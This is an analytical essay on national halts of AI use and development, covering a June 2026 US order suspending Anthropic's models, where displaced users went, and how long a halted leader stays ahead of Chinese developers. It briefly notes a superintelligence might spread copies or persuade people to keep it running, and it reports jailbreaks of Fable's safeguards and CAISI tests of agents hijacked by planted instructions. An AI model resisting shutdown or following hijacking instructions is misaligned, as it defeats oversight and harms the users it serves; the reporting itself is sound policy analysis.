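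MIRI's draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and members could take stronger measures to disrupt a project that came close to superintelligence.

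A national use suspension would hardly help with this danger. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI, because the danger it addresses comes from training more capable systems. If someone did train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to control its use worldwide. By then, a country that had kept AI out of its own ministries would have gained very little. Rendall and colleagues add that people couldn't count on switching a superintelligence off, since it could spread copies of itself or persuade someone to leave it running.

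All this seems right if superintelligence would be as dangerous as MIRI thinks. But a national halt that can't rule out the catastrophe could still make it less likely. Only a few developers are serious contenders to build superintelligence, and a US suspension of development would remove several of them for as long as it lasted. Whether that lowers the total risk depends on how the remaining developers respond. Rendall and colleagues also believe that losing control of AI would endanger everyone, whoever won the race, yet they recommend that the US work on safety both on its own and with other countries.

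MIRI's argument also has little bearing on the dangers that stay where AI is used. The draft mentions risks such as economic disruption and misuse, but says humanity could probably survive them. Protecting the benefits office can reasonably seem like a distraction to someone who expects superintelligence to arrive within a few years and kill everyone. People who think it is decades away, or that slow dependence is more likely to lead to disaster, have more reason to care about what a country can do at home.

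### A country with no leading developers

A national halt is hardest to justify in a country that imports its AI, because it can't slow progress elsewhere. Most advice to such countries points away from a halt. The think tank Chatham House considers complete independence from American and Chinese AI unachievable. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that these countries secure access to the best foreign AI and build up other sources of leverage, such as factories and semiconductors. The forum writer eva b thinks they may have to ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty once it has won. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which she co-wrote, calls this strategy "Vassal's Wager".

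These recommendations mostly concern a country's power relative to others. A halt would probably reduce that power, but it could still make the country's own institutions safer. Suppose a country faces a 3% annual chance of an AI catastrophe, with 2% coming from its own institutions' use of AI and 1% from attacks, escapes and superintelligence abroad. A halt that ended all AI use in those institutions would cut the total to 1%, even if AI progress worldwide continued as before.

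The halt would have to cover foreign services. If foreign companies supplied 90% of the AI those institutions used, and the risk was proportional to use, an order against domestic providers alone would cut the total risk only from 3% to 2.8%. The halt would also have to cover Danish software that passes its users' requests to a foreign model, since the foreign model would still make the decision.

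Governments already have some means to stop the use of foreign AI models at home. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer, including the European Union, and found that legal duties fall mainly on the organisations that buy and use AI. Domestic regulators already supervise banks and some other firms, and could order them to stop using a foreign model without needing the developer's help. But only 22% of the provisions Schwab and colleagues found were binding, so most of these governments would probably need new legislation before they could order a general halt.

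An importing country might prefer to demand a safer model, but it has less power to get one. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just give stricter countries more paperwork. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost too much, so the whole world would get the safer one. The second view may hold for a market as large as the EU. A small country has little leverage over a developer, but it can order its own hospitals to stop using a model.

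If nearly all of the danger came from abroad, even a perfect domestic halt would barely reduce it, and the government would do better to pursue an international agreement.

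## What displaced users would move to

No government has suspended a whole class of AI systems, so nobody has measured where users would go. The closest case was in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models for almost three weeks and asked OpenAI to hold back a new one.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. That Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched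 both models off for everyone, but its older models stayed available.

The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act allows the department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but an order covering all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented.

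The stated reason for the order was national security. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the order did little to reduce the danger that prompted it, because anyone who wanted that exploit could have got it from a model that was still available.

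The ban ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Fable came back on 1 July, after nineteen days by Anthropic's dates, though *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) counts twenty.

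OpenAI's case was milder and displaced no one, because nobody lost a model they had been using. On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would at first offer its new models only to a small group of partners known to the government. It opened them to the public on 9 July after further government testing, although a White House official said the company had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

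### Where Anthropic's users went

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, counted the tokens (word fragments) that users sent to each developer's models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of 9 June to 17.6% in the week of 23 June. Over the same period, the share of the GLM models, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from 0% to 6.7%. According to the post, GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

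The post's figures only weakly support that. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and a cheap new model would have attracted users anyway. GLM also had some traffic before then, as the daily counts show an older version at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or between 1% and 2% of the total. Three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent, together lost more than nine percentage points, so GLM may have taken most of its traffic from them. The combined share of the five Chinese developers in the post fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%, while OpenAI's rose from 2.9% to 4.5%.

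If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share of tokens on this platform, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion in the last week of June. It handled 5.6 trillion, so the withdrawal may have displaced about a trillion tokens a week there. OpenAI's traffic grew by about 0.6 trillion and GLM's by almost 2 trillion. OpenAI could have absorbed most of that trillion, or GLM all of it, so these figures are compatible with almost any leakage rate.

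American businesses barely shifted their spending to Chinese models. Ramp, a corporate card company that can see what its customers pay for, found that 42.4% of American businesses paid Anthropic in June, up 1.4 percentage points, even though Anthropic's best models were unavailable for more than half of the month. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. This measure would not show the change if a company kept its Claude subscription but moved half of its work to GLM.

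Some of Anthropic's customers may have gone to OpenAI and come back. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* put Anthropic's share of AI spending by Slash customers at 47.6% in June and 67.9% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 49.9% to 30.0%. But total AI spending in this sample doubled in a month, so a few large customers could explain the change in shares.

Most Fable users probably went back to an older Claude model, since it was in the same app and Fable had been on sale for only three days. Even a month after Fable returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. There seem to be no good data on how many users switched back, or how many stopped using AI altogether for the tasks they had used Fable for.

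### Why an industry-wide halt would differ

The June order left almost every close substitute on sale, whereas an industry-wide halt would leave many users with Chinese models as their best option. Such a halt would probably also last longer, giving companies more reason to rebuild their software around a foreign model. Few will do that if they expect the old one back within weeks. In an interview during the ban for *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said he expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the US until Washington explained how it would judge new models. Whatever the leakage rate was in June, it would probably be higher under an industry-wide halt.

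Estimates of how much people already use Chinese models depend heavily on whom the researchers count:

- On OpenRouter, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.
- Among American businesses on Ramp, only 3.6% used platforms that offer open-weight models in August, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warns that true use is likely lower, because those platforms sell closed models too.
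- RAND researchers counted visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese chat sites from 135 countries, as Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) describes. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025.

OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so its figures overstate how much a typical office uses Chinese ones. Ramp's figures may understate how much an office would use Chinese models after a halt, because its customers can still buy American ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate work, such as summarising documents and answering customers, doesn't need the smartest model. A company that has never tried a Chinese model could probably move much of that work to one if it had to.

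Token counts also exaggerate leakage. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a typical task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used about 16,000. A company that moved a job from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would therefore use more than two and a half times as many tokens abroad as it had at home for the same work. However, lower prices could increase the amount of work. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50, so some users might run far more agents than before.

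A shortage of computing power could limit leakage. Chinese companies would need enough chips to serve tens of millions of new users, and export controls restrict their supply. But an order that covered only American models would leave chips idle in American data centres, and within days the owners could rent those chips out to run Chinese open-weight models.

### A weaker substitute

Displaced users would have to accept a somewhat weaker model. Gordon reported in June that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. DeepSeek has reason to understate the gap, but Ramp also estimated in August that open-weight models were only a few months behind.

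A gap of a few months between a suspended model and its substitute can matter a great deal if the newer model gained a dangerous ability in that time. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't turn them into a working attack by itself. Suppose a newer American model could build such an attack, and a suspension left users with nothing better than Sol. Even if every user switched, nobody could get a working attack from the substitute. If 80% of use moved and the substitute were 5% as hazardous, only 4% of the original risk would return.

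The government would have to test the substitute on the dangerous task, because a model that ranks lower overall may still be able to do it. Fable was far stronger overall than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, but Haiku could write the exploit that alarmed the government. The suspension's benefit would also shrink as foreign models improved. If the substitute became able to carry out complete attacks six months into the suspension, and was then as hazardous as the suspended model, 80% of the risk would return.

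A weaker model can also increase the risk of accidents. An agent that misreads a hospital's records more often will make more harmful mistakes, unless the staff notice its limits and check its work. Switching to a weaker model could therefore lower the risk of a sophisticated cyberattack while raising the risk of a hospital error.

### An equal substitute with poorer safeguards

On some tasks, the models displaced users would move to are at least as capable as the ones they would lose. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding tool at detecting software vulnerabilities. When models are equally capable, their relative hazard depends mainly on how well each one resists misuse.

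The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted instructions meant to divert them, for example into sending phishing emails or giving away passwords. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on the leading American models.

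If the substitute were 12 times as hazardous overall, the halt would raise total risk once more than about 8% of use moved to it, but that multiple would be a poor estimate for most displaced users. Someone who wants help with a crime could already choose DeepSeek before the halt, so the halt doesn't cause that choice. The people it displaces were using American models, mostly for harmless work, so the 94% figure has little bearing on them. The result on hijacked agents matters more, because it concerns users who mean no harm but fall victim to someone else's instructions. Even there, the extra danger depends on what the agent can reach and how often attackers try to hijack it.

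CAISI's parent department promotes American AI abroad, and Lutnick presented the findings as a warning against relying on foreign models. The choice of DeepSeek as the comparison suited the department, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. A January 2025 test by researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania suggests that the problem isn't specific to Chinese models. They tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. All of them worked on DeepSeek R1, 96% worked on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and 26% worked on OpenAI's closed o1-preview. Cisco also has an interest in the results, because it sells AI security products. Both tests are more than a year old, and newer models such as Kimi K3 may do better or worse.

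Open-weight models have a safety disadvantage that better training can't fully remove, because many of the safeguards on closed models are separate from the model. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Fable and keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks. OpenAI can pause a risky answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it looks for patterns across a user's account. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine can leave out all of these safeguards and retrain the model to refuse less. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Even if Alibaba trained Qwen carefully, it couldn't make sure that all of those versions stayed safe.

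### The same model served from abroad

A suspended model may still be running in another country. If people at home can reach it there, each use is about as hazardous as before, so the share of the risk that returns roughly equals the leakage rate.

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of software developers in Italy with that of developers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. Some developers may have recovered by working without AI, but the study suggests that a block on one service can lose much of its effect on skilled users within days.

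The June order worked much better than Italy's measure because the US government could go to the developer, while Italy could only keep Italians away from a foreign service. Anthropic switched its models off on its own servers and withdrew them from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so an American user gained nothing by connecting through Canada. A host country that exempted its companies' foreign customers would lose this advantage, because its own residents could pose as foreigners.

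The developer can't do this with a model whose parameters it has published. If Meta had to suspend Llama, companies abroad could keep serving their copies, and some might offer versions without the original safeguards. The relative hazard would then be above 1, although users would think they were getting the same model.

### Chat, agents and critical systems

Consumer chatbot use would easily move abroad, since the RAND figures show how quickly people will try a new chatbot. Many casual users wouldn't bother to switch, though, and a holiday plan from DeepSeek is no more dangerous than one from ChatGPT. But the few people who want help with something like a weapon pose much more risk than the average user.

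Users could switch the models that run their agents almost as quickly, and agents can do more harm. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between coding models "minimal". The popular coding tools Cline and Kilo Code added GLM-5.2 on the day it came out. A company could keep the same agent, with the same access to its files, and change only the model that runs it. If the new model were easier to hijack, the company would be less safe.

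AI use in critical systems would probably move abroad the least. A grid operator can't quickly replace the software that balances its network, because it has to test the new system and satisfy its regulator. The government also knows who the grid operators are and can take away their licences, which isn't true of people with a laptop and a downloaded model. An engineer might still privately ask a foreign chatbot about a fault, but that chatbot couldn't operate the grid's equipment.

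These differences matter because the leakage rate and the relative hazard have to be multiplied separately for each kind of use. The numbers below are invented:

| Kind of use | Share of the risk before the halt | Leakage rate | Relative hazard | Share of the original risk that returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 10% | 60% | 1 | 6% |
| Automated agents | 40% | 50% | 3 | 60% |
| Critical systems | 50% | 5% | 2 | 5% |

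In this example, 71% of the risk returns, so the halt lowers the total by 29%. Nearly all of the returning risk comes from agents. If their relative hazard were 5 rather than 3, agents alone would bring back all of the original risk, and the total would be 11% higher than before the halt. A government in this position should worry much more about companies quietly changing the model behind their agents than about people using DeepSeek as a chatbot.

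### Adding foreign services to the order

An order that also covered foreign models would affect businesses most. Most of them want to stay within the law, and auditors can check what they pay for. The government could also order American marketplaces such as OpenRouter to stop sending requests from the US to any model in the suspended class. American data centres would have to stop hosting Chinese open-weight models too. That would close an important route for people who can't run the largest models themselves.

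The order would have to define the suspended models by what they can do, because there are more than 100,000 versions of Qwen alone and a list of banned names would be out of date within a day. But applying that definition would require someone to test the models, and nobody can test a version that its owner never publishes.

Users who already had a copy of a model and the hardware to run it could keep using it. This small minority would probably be skilled and could include some of the most dangerous users.

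The order would also leave foreign customers free to replace the American models they had lost, as Anthropic's were in June.

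## How long a halted country stays ahead

If the US stopped developing AI, Chinese companies would carry on and probably catch up. The simplest estimate of how long they would take is the raw lead, which is how many months ago American companies reached the capability that Chinese companies have now. The AI Futures Project puts the raw lead at four to eight months, but it expects China to need about a year to catch up with a halted US because Chinese developers would have less to copy. MIRI estimated only about six months for a US pause.

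*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the raw lead a backward-looking gap and the catch-up time a forward-looking one. The forward-looking gap is less certain because it is a forecast that depends on the follower's computing power and talent, and on how much its own AI speeds up its research.

Both estimates are for a halt in development. A halt in use would affect copying differently.

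### A follower that copies

Gan models a leader and a follower whose best systems differ in capability by a gap, G. The follower's own research advances it by an amount a each month, whatever the leader does. Diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader's work, closes a fixed share d of the gap each month. The follower's total speed is therefore a + dG.

Suppose the follower has stayed six months behind the leader, a gap of 100 points on some capability scale. It must then gain about 16.7 points a month. If 3.4 of those points come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion, then d, the monthly gain from diffusion as a share of the gap, is 13.3%.

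In the first month after the leader stops, the follower gains almost as much as before, because it still has plenty to copy. But each month it has less to learn from the leader, so it slows down. The gap falls to 59 points after three months, 31 after six and 13 after nine, and it closes after twelve. In the last month the follower gains less than 4 points, nearly all from its own research.

Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

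catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = dG / a.

Here G is the gap on the day the leader halts, and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion on that day divided by its progress from the other source. In the example, u is 13.3 divided by 3.4, or about 3.9, so the share of progress that comes from diffusion, u / (1 + u), is about 80%. The logarithm of 1 + u, or 4.9, is about 1.59, and dividing that by 0.133 gives 12 months.

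The formula follows from how the gap G shrinks after the halt. Each month it falls by a + dG, or d × (G + a/d), so G + a/d shrinks at the constant rate d. When the gap reaches zero, G + a/d has fallen to a/d, a reduction by a factor of 1 + u. That takes ln(1 + u) / d months.

Nobody has a good scale for measuring a and G directly, but the ratio of catch-up time to raw lead doesn't require one. The raw lead over a follower that keeps pace is G / (a + dG) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u, which depends only on u. The ratio is 1 with no diffusion and rises as diffusion becomes more important.

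### Where the twelve months comes from

Gan took the raw lead and the year China would need to catch up from the AI Futures Project as inputs, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. If the raw lead is six months, diffusion has to supply about 80% of the follower's progress. The share rises to 94% for a four-month lead and falls to 58% for an eight-month lead. Anyone who doubts that Chinese developers copy this much also has reason to doubt the one-year estimate.

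Running the formula in the other direction shows how much depends on the diffusion share:

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time with a 4-month raw lead | With a 6-month raw lead | With an 8-month raw lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 20% | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

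If half of China's progress comes from American work, a US that halts with a six-month lead stays ahead for a little over eight months. This small gain grows quickly only once most of China's progress comes from American work.

In the simple formula, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. In Gan's fuller version, computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research. This version begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so it describes a future race more than the present one. When he fits it to the same six and twelve months, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

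This fit implies that, at the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research would run at about 13% of the leader's full speed, which the leader could reach with 1.7% of its computing power. That seems low for China. Even *America First*, an essay arguing that the US might be able to slow AI progress alone, describes Chinese developers as extremely talented and says that American companies have adopted several techniques those developers pioneered.

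Gan tests stronger followers, all six months behind when the leader halts. A follower that gets 61% of its progress from diffusion catches up in 9.1 months, and one that gets 41% catches up in 7.6 months. A follower that has kept pace entirely through its own research takes 6.0 months. One with as much computing power as the leader and no diffusion takes only 4.4 months, because it repeats the leader's last six months of progress with more computing power than the leader had at the time.

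### How much Chinese developers copy

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. The companies, they said, used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it significantly shortened their development times.

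The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. The campaigns show that the companies wanted the data, but not how much it helped. As *On Kimi K3* points out, Moonshot would distil American models even if it gained only a little. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *On Kimi K3* agrees that distillation from Claude played a part but says it is far from the whole explanation for K3's performance. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its practical performance may be about what one would expect from a model that large.

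A Reuters investigation in November found the same disagreement. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) quotes a US official who said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have reasons to slant their answers, since American officials were pressing China to restrain its companies, and people close to those companies would presumably rather credit the companies' own engineers.

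Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show how distillation is done in practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on this method could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. A follower in that position would slow down after the leader stopped, much as in Gan's model.

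Distillation may also have become less useful. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), developers now use distilled data mostly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which trains it on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The largest gains come from this reinforcement learning, which a follower has to run on its own chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds that copying a model's behaviour works badly for long tasks, even when the copy's benchmark scores are similar. If so, Chinese models that rely on distillation may be further behind on long tasks than their scores suggest. The raw lead would then be longer than it looks, and capabilities would spread less readily to followers.

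However, distillation is only one kind of diffusion. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several others. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's open-weight Llama. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers.

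Sometimes a follower learns a great deal just from seeing that something works. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it built the model. But rivals now knew that letting a model reason at length before answering could greatly improve its results, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If American companies stopped developing AI, they would provide no more such demonstrations, and Chinese companies would have to try more ideas without knowing which would work.

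Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to think that companies abroad would slow down considerably without the halted country's new ideas to copy. Many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power. Companies with less are unlikely to find new ideas faster, but they can keep up by replicating those of others.

"One factor among several" is therefore compatible with a high diffusion share. The two people who spoke to Reuters also mentioned advances in algorithms and model design. Those advances could include many ideas from American companies, or Chinese engineers could have invented most of them. Arbel and Tokson think o1 moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate as well as follow.

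It is also uncertain whether Chinese developers would find a replacement for distillation once they had less to copy. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback for some of them. It would hurt independent companies most, while large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* similarly argues that Chinese experts could write training data as good as what American companies buy, and that developers distil mainly because it is cheaper. Gan's formula doesn't account for this kind of adaptation, because he sets the path of the follower's own research in advance. A real follower that spent more on research as it had less to copy would catch up sooner than the formula predicts.

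Nobody has measured the diffusion share. Gan says his 81% is a result of his assumptions, and *America First* calls its own argument speculation with little evidence. The essay usefully suggests measuring how much of each new foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American ones. Until someone does, for a raw lead of six months, an estimate of roughly seven to twelve months seems easier to defend than a full year. That range corresponds to a diffusion share between about 30% and 80%.

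### Slowing down without stopping

A leader can keep its lead for longer if it slows down instead of stopping. In Gan's simple version, the follower never overtakes the leader if the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the earlier example, the leader could cut its speed from 16.7 points a month to 3.4 and stay ahead. In the fuller version, it would need to keep only about 0.86% of its computing power in research, compared with 50% at full speed.

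Suppose the leader in the example slows to 5 points a month. The gap then shrinks and levels off at about 12 points. The leader stays ahead, but if it later discovers a serious danger and has to stop completely, the follower would need only about three months to catch up. Slowing down early would have used up most of the lead time the leader might want later.

A country that loses its lead may also regain it. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops for three years and the follower overtakes it. Less than four months after restarting, the original leader still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It recovers because its computing power kept growing during the halt, and the follower had nobody to copy from after taking the lead. A government might still fear what a rival could do with a temporary advantage, but anyone who says the US could never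 recover from being overtaken would also need to show why.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and expects that it would. But the US would have to notice in time, and companies would need to restart large training runs. If noticing and restarting took three months, the halt could last only nine months of a twelve-month window.

### Giving the leader more time

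A government can lengthen the window by making it harder for the follower to copy or to do its own research. Gan tests three changes in the fuller version of his model, starting from a catch-up time of twelve months:

- Halving the rate of diffusion raises it to 14.9 months.
- Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months.
- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3 months.

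The follower with no diffusion catches up in only six months because it never needed diffusion; its own research was strong enough to keep pace. The follower whose diffusion is halved takes longer, 14.9 months, because it used to depend on copying and has lost half of its access. In the simple version, a follower that got 80% of its progress from diffusion and suddenly lost all access to it would need about two and a half years to catch up.

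Halving diffusion adds less than three months to the lead because most of the follower's progress comes from its own research by the time it has nearly caught up. That research supplies only a fifth of the follower's speed on the day of the halt but nearly all of it a year later. Restrictions on chips have most of their effect in this later period. However, slowing the follower's research by a quarter would require cutting its computing power by about 44%, if research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes.

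Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, according to AsiaOne. Distillation can undercut such limits, because a developer short of chips can pay once for an expensive answer from an American model and use it in training many times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the appeal of distillation. Chip controls would therefore work better if American companies also protected their models from it.

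The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that AI companies watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and share what they find with cloud platforms and other AI companies. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training another model. This would be difficult to do well, because honest customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers. The Chinese companies spread their requests across many providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models.

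Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that capabilities built on distillation may not last as detection improves. If he is right, the US could halt development with less risk of losing its lead than its officials usually admit. If Chinese progress depends on copying American models, it is unlikely to continue at the same speed once those models stop improving.

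Gan's figures show how much time these measures would gain if they worked, but he does not estimate what they would cost or whether governments could carry them out. Nobody knows whether better detection could halve diffusion, especially since it would do little to stop diffusion through published research or people changing jobs.

### Withdrawing public models

Unlike a development suspension, a use suspension that shut down American models would stop Chinese companies from distilling them. If the US suspended both use and development, and distillation made up half of all diffusion, Gan's result for halved diffusion would apply and the window would be nearly fifteen months.

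That gain would be smaller because developers would keep the answers they had already collected, and collecting them doesn't take long. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 in June, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Fable was on public sale for only three days that month.

Developers could also switch to distilling open-weight models. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best of these are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so developers don't need access to Claude or GPT. But an open-weight model mainly helps developers whose own models are weaker. If the strongest one still available were Chinese, its makers would gain little from distilling it.

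Revenue from displaced customers could also help the follower. In the simple version of the model, the follower's own research would have to run about 60% faster to cancel the benefit of halving diffusion. That would take more than two and a half times as much computing power, which Chinese companies probably couldn't buy quickly under export controls, even with many new customers.

The order would have to cover foreign customers, because otherwise Chinese developers could use resellers in other countries, as they already do.

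A use suspension by itself might even widen the lead, at least for a while. *America First* points out that slower public releases need not mean much slower progress inside companies. American developers could keep improving models that nobody outside could use, although they would have less revenue to fund the work. But they would also keep running the internal systems that the government might have most reason to fear.

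Withdrawing a model from the public doesn't protect it from theft. The parameters still exist on the company's servers, and a thief who copies them gets the whole model without reconstructing it from its answers. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a foreign government. Arbel and Tokson report at least one known breach in which someone stole proprietary data from a major AI company's systems, and they think others may have gone unnoticed.

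Gan's model leaves out sudden theft of this kind, since the follower in it closes a steady share of the gap each month. A halt makes such a theft more damaging. A stolen model is out of date within months if American companies are still advancing, but if they have stopped, the theft of their best model ends their lead immediately.

A halt would also give companies time to improve their security. If they race ahead with poor security, China might obtain each dangerous new capability soon after they do, however long their lead appears to be. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the US with a larger lead by the time anyone has superhuman AI. A government that had suspended use could also order companies to move their most capable models to storage with no network connection. It couldn't do this if it suspended only development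 and the models stayed on sale, because customers would still need to reach the servers that run them.

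## Whether the time gained lowers the risk

Supporters of a halt mostly want to give researchers time to find a way to keep very capable AI under control. Their argument has three premises: the halt delays the dangerous capability, researchers find a method of control during the delay, and everyone who could still cause a catastrophe adopts it. If nobody finds a method, or the remaining developers ignore it, the halt only postpones the catastrophe. A few more months of life for everyone would be worth having, but the risk would be the same.

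In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes capability restraint, which holds development back, from safety progress, which makes new capabilities safer to build, and risk evaluation, which tracks how dangerous they are. A suspension provides only capability restraint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about voluntary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, which he thought were still missing.

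### How much delay a halt causes

A six-week halt may delay dangerous AI by only a few days. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted time to protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a very substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

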